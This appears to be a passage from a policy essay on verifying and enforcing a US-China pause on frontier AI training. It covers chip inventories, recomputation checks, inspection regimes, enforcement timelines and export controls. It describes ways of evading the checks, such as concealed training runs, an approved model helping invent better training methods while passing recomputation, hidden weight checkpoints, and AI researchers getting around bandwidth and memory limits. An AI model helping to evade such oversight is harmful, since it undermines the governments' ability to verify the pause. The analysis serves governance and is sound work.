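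Fithian believes the scale of frontier training makes cheating hard even before the new chips arrive. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and doubts that anyone could do this while pretending to use the chips for something else. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, the run would have used roughly 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Fithian's argument is good if a pause forbids only models beyond today's frontier. But MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is several hundred times lower, and an owner could conceal a run of that size much more easily.

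Training methods could also improve a lot over ten years. If they became three times as efficient every year, a run that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 FLOP by the end, which about three H100s could perform in 90 days. The Mint article acknowledges that the plan's duration depends on how fast methods improve. The plan would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves" to keep some training-capable chips, which inspectors would have to watch for the whole period.

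The plan would still require checking workloads. Existing chips would keep working for years, so governments would have to find nearly all of them and confirm that they weren't being used for training. Fithian says the tools for this are still in development and will take some time to become reliable.

### Is checking inference enough?

If inference is verified first, most declared chips could keep earning money during a pause, and inspectors could follow a simple rule that forbids anything they can't reproduce with a model on an approved list. The main argument against relying on this alone is Clymer's analysis of reinforcement learning. He expects that training would hardly slow at all with the errors that current prototypes allow.

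*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that checks on declared chips can't prevent developers from inventing better methods in a secret data centre and using them there. An approved model could also help a researcher design a more efficient training method, and its answers would pass every recomputation test because the declared model did write them. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know something about the content of the answers, which the privacy-preserving methods try to hide.

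Plan A, as the Astral Codex Ten post summarises it, goes beyond inference checks. Some data centres would continue to train models, but they would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their runs, and be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Together with an inventory of chips, these rules would cover more ways to cheat than inference checks alone. They would also require checks on training, where exact recomputation is less advanced than it is for inference.

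Inspectors could also go inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that American and Chinese inspectors could verify a slowdown without new technology if they had broad physical access to AI developers and could read their messages and work logs. They would look for the people and decisions behind a secret training run, neither of which a network tap can detect. But each country would have to let the other's officials into its most valuable laboratories.

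### How soon the methods could be ready

Clymer gives the most specific estimates, by asking which measures governments could install securely with one year's notice.

| Measure | Clymer's estimate | State of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fast cables between racks | Yes | Needs only ordinary equipment |
| Limiting each rack to text | Yes | Needs only simple devices |
| Recomputing answers | Probably | Exact in Cankaya's tests of inference |
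| Accounting for computing or memory | Probably | No robust demonstration when Clymer wrote |
| Wiping memory | Possibly impractical | A proposal |

He first called it an open question whether governments could quickly add effective checks to existing data centres. After talking to more people, he added that recomputation and a check on memory would probably work, and predicted prototypes within a few months. He is surest about slower cables and text-only links, but he thinks reinforcement learning would largely get around both.

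Other assessments are harder to compare because they assume different amounts of access. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient today, but it would put chips in monitored sites and let inspectors shut down whatever they could not verify. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart found that many of the ideal technical methods weren't yet feasible, but that physical inspections could often replace them. Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford similarly concluded in 2025 that countries could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI is more pessimistic. He told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that if the US president had to make sure tomorrow that China had stopped, the technology to do it confidently would not exist.

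These positions are compatible if the optimists are describing intrusive inspections and Harris means checks that a suspicious government would accept. War on the Rocks argues that governments must choose between the two, because each increase in assurance may reveal something of strategic value. In 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists had proposed neither number, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

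Clymer expects developers to need at least a year to find ways around his stricter measures, which might be long enough to develop better security features for chips. That estimate assumes that humans are doing the research. If powerful AI systems were already inventing training methods when the pause began, he sees no fundamental reason why limits on bandwidth or memory would have to slow them down.

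## Who inspects, and what follows a violation

Someone has to give inspectors the right to enter a building before they can install a power sensor or recompute an answer, and someone has to decide whether what they find is a violation. Under a pause, each country's own agencies, the two rival governments, or an international inspectorate could do both jobs.

| | National agency | Two states | International inspectorate |
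|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Officials of the home country | Officials of the other country | Staff from many countries |
| Who sees the data | The home government | The rival government | The inspectorate, which passes on its conclusions |
| What protects secrets | Domestic law | Escorts, covers and agreed equipment | The same, plus confidentiality rules for staff |
| Who decides on a breach | The agency or a court | Each government for itself | A council of member states |

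### National agencies

A national agency has the strongest powers over companies. With a warrant, its officers can search any building in the country, seize records and arrest people who lie to them.

Chinese regulators can already inspect a developer's training data and algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. But the binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, so they might not cover a model that a company trained only for itself. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes giving an independent evaluator a permanent place inside an AI company during training, but neither Chinese nor American law provides for this.

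The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that reports by developers do not replace outside oversight. A national agency's reports have the same weakness if its own government is cheating. *Local detours on a narrow path* makes a similar criticism of a treaty proposal by the campaign group ControlAI. The proposal relies on independent national regulators that could shut down projects and dissolve companies, but such independence is unrealistic in a one-party state. Someone else therefore has to check the national agencies, although they would still do most of the daily work because no foreign body could supervise every company.

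### Two states inspecting each other

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each country inspect sites on the other's territory up to 18 times a year. Inspectors gave 32 hours' notice of their arrival and named the base only after landing. At a missile base, they chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could keep under covers. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by early 2023.

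Under New START, a joint US-Russian commission discussed disputes, but each government decided for itself whether the other had violated the treaty. This worked while both wanted the treaty. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. After inspections stopped, both governments could still monitor missile silos and submarines by satellite. Satellites could not verify a training pause, because they can't detect what a chip is computing.

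Brazil and Argentina made a sturdier arrangement in 1991. Their joint nuclear agency sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects both countries. If one government stops cooperating, the other can still turn to the international agency.

American and Chinese inspectors would have to protect model weights, which are much easier to steal than a warhead. A model with a trillion weights fits on one portable drive. Under the broad access that AI Frontiers proposes, auditors would also learn a company's research plans. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong suggests cryptographic proofs as a safeguard. These would reduce what inspectors need to see, but inspectors would still have to enter buildings to look for undeclared chips.

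### An international inspectorate

Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, the inspectorate's technical staff would choose the verification methods and update them without renegotiating the treaty. They could post inspectors and tamper-proof cameras on site, rerun declared work at the inspectorate's own facility, and limit how fast chips calculate or communicate. Rerunning a company's work at that facility could expose its model to people from rival countries, despite the treaty's aim of limiting what inspectors see.

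The draft follows the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff make about 3,000 visits a year to more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other sites. In countries that have accepted its stronger rules, inspectors can demand access to a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. AI would probably need more visits. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Visiting each one monthly would mean 4,000 to 16,000 visits a year, not counting smaller sites.

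Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report what they find, but the agency's board of 35 countries decides whether a state has broken the rules. Enforcement can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, the board declared Iran in violation in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The United States and China could each veto any Security Council enforcement against themselves.

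Scher and colleagues would give the main decisions to an Executive Council that starts with only those two countries. If both had to agree before the council could declare a breach, either could block a ruling against itself. The proposal partly avoids this problem by supporting each government's own verification, so neither would need a vote to learn what the other was doing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection right of the three regimes. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes against it within 12 hours of the request. Inspectors need to give only 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country. The host can cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, but must then offer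 other evidence that it isn't hiding weapons.

No country is known to have used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish and invites a retaliatory one, and each year without a request makes the first one more provocative. An AI agreement could avoid this by giving each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, as New START did, so that visiting a suspicious warehouse in Shenzhen or Texas would be routine rather than an accusation.

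### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 24 November 2026, twelve researchers from the United States, China and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint study of how the United States and China could check each other. They draw on past cooperation and examine how to turn broad goals for AI into specific, testable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways to develop the tools so that both countries trust them. They consider some methods more mature than others and want more research, more testing, and talks with officials and companies. The paper commits neither government to anything, but Beijing may find it easier to accept methods that Chinese researchers helped to develop.

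The official talks have not reached this subject. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first exchange was part of the September trade negotiations. Days later, both governments announced the channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except for the term each uses for AI.

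Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China AI dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent announced this afterwards and that no written statement from the talks includes it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and by early December neither seems to have reported a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

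An incident channel relies on governments to report their own accidents, so it wouldn't reveal a training run that a government wanted to hide. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejects any slowdown agreement. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He also said China had already rejected slowing down. The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, called for more dialogue on AI, though not for inspections.

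### Acting before the run is finished

A training pause works only if governments can stop a forbidden run before it produces the model:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < length of the run

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long the second and third steps can take. On its slowest schedule, inspectors give 12 hours' notice, wait up to 108 hours for access and then spend up to 84 hours on site, a total of eight and a half days. The final report can take another 30 days, but a government could act before then on what the inspectors told it when they left.

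The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site. If a party to the agreement complained to the Security Council of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no member could use its veto to protect Iran. Together, the two steps could take 54 days, not counting the earlier rounds of talks that the agreement required.

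This table shows how much time each procedure would leave for detection, assuming H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and, in the faster case, a power cut as soon as the inspection ends.

| Forbidden run | Length | Left for detection if the rest takes 8.5 days | Left if the rest takes 54 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP on 3,250 chips | 90 days | 81 days | 36 days |
| 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips | 29 days | 21 days | None |
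| 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 chips | 3 days | None | None |
| 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 chips | 7 hours | None | None |

Monthly visits suit the cluster of 3,250 chips. If inspectors arrive unannounced at random times, on average once a month, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one visit falls within the 81 days. The chance drops to 59 per cent with quarterly visits and 20 per cent with yearly visits. Monthly visits give only a 70 per cent chance if confirmation and response take 54 days. These figures assume that the inspectors recognise training when they see it.

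A site with 100,000 chips needs weekly visits even if the only concern is a month-long run of 10^26 FLOP. Visits are useless against a three-day run, so inspectors would need sensors that report at least every hour. Suppose a sensor raised the alarm after one hour, inspectors on site took 12 hours to confirm it, and the power went off 12 hours later. The chips would have performed about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP by then, a third of the planned run and well over the draft treaty's limit. To enforce that limit at such a site, governments would have to make the run impossible, for example by restricting the links between racks, or agree that the power goes off automatically when evidence stops arriving.

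The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its inspection schedules on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into bomb parts. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month, because converting it would take a few weeks at most. For spent fuel, which takes longer to process, the goal is three months, and for low-enriched uranium it is a year. A pause could similarly require constant monitoring of the largest clusters and monthly visits to small ones. Inspections would have to become more frequent as chips and training methods improved.

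Stopping a training run late has some value, because a half-trained model is usually less capable than a finished one. But the developer saves copies of the weights throughout training and can hide them anywhere. Someone could later resume training from the last copy, so inspectors couldn't consider the run over even after seizing the chips.

### Punishing companies

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who deliberately breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. In April 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives without licences. The sales had ended 19 months earlier, so a penalty like this can deter other companies but would come too late to stop a training run.

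BIS can put foreign companies on its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send them controlled goods then needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. This hurts companies that depend on American technology. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 but still makes most of China's AI chips.

None of these penalties apply to training itself, so every country that joined a pause would need to make forbidden training runs a crime under its own law. Fines alone would be a weak deterrent, because a company that expected a model to earn billions of dollars might pay them and train it anyway. Prison sentences for executives and the loss of the chips would be harder to treat as a business expense.

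### Responding to a state

Other governments cannot prosecute a state that runs its own secret project, but they can withdraw benefits, which is the mildest response. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical-weapons agencies help their members with peaceful uses of the technology, which gives countries a reason to join. Scher and colleagues propose offering AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and a country that cheated could lose access to it.

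Cutting off rented computing is the fastest response when the chips are abroad, because a provider can close an account within minutes. Stopping chip deliveries works much more slowly. At the annual replacement rate of 0.45 per cent that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose only about 110 in 90 days, too few to delay a training run. A ban on deliveries would mainly prevent the state from building a bigger cluster next year.

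Economic sanctions can do far more damage, but the target may accept that damage if it expects the model to give it a decisive military advantage. Sanctions against the United States or China would also hurt the countries that imposed them. Smaller states are easier to pressure, and Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by both powers could persuade or suppress nearly all other developers.

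Some proposals include force. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that governments must be willing to bomb a data centre being used to develop superintelligence if its owner refuses to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes threats that escalate from espionage and sabotage to attacks on data centres. The threat of attack might deter a small state, but it is hard to believe when made against a nuclear power, and a false alarm could start a war.

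Military force can also end the inspections that everyone depends on. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors could then no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An attack on one data centre might similarly leave inspectors unable to track the country's other chips.

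### Do export controls help or hinder a deal?

Chinese companies want American chips, so the United States has something to offer. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that slows both countries. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, think a longer American lead would strengthen the US position in negotiations and allow more time to manage the risks.

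The November 2026 rule on rented computing is a first, ambiguous test. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after BIS announced the rule, and China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing wants to stop a spiral of further controls. This is evidence of leverage, but China has conceded nothing on inspections or training.

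Trump seems to see a conflict between the two aims. He put off tougher chip limits before the summit and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how each country's restrictions on the other's AI models encourage new restrictions in return. MacCarthy sees the official dialogue as a way out of this escalation.

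Leverage also depends on which chips Washington withholds. Bessent has complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and Beijing has blocked imports. A threat to stop selling H200s would therefore achieve little. Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips would be a stronger incentive, but sending them to China before inspections worked would add to the stock that a pause must control.

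Export controls do more lasting harm to verification. They encourage China to make its own chips in factories that outsiders cannot inspect, and they create a stock of smuggled chips whose owners have good reason to hide them. Both make an inventory harder to complete. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in return for access to Chinese factories, but that offer is useful only if Washington is willing to give up the controls. If Washington intends to keep its lead whatever China does, Beijing gains nothing by agreeing to inspections.

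### Could the United States slow down alone?

A slowdown by the United States alone would avoid most of these negotiations. *America First* argues that this may be possible because only one country can currently produce a frontier model. In support, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models trail by six or seven months, but would trail by 13 or 14 without American models, data and ideas to learn from. If American companies released their models later, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from them.

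The larger figure comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It estimates that the leading American companies have 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, training their own models on the output of American ones. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, giving up half of the American companies' computing power would cost about three months of the lead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

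The argument is reasonable for a modest slowdown but much weaker for a pause. If American developers paused, Chinese developers could catch up by continuing to learn from the models already on the market. Scher and colleagues expect that to take around six months. Even if it took 14 months, a two-year pause would lose the lead. Scher and colleagues also estimate that a pause by the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up with both.

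Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards against copying have cut the data available for distillation by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, which would give the United States more time to slow down. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.
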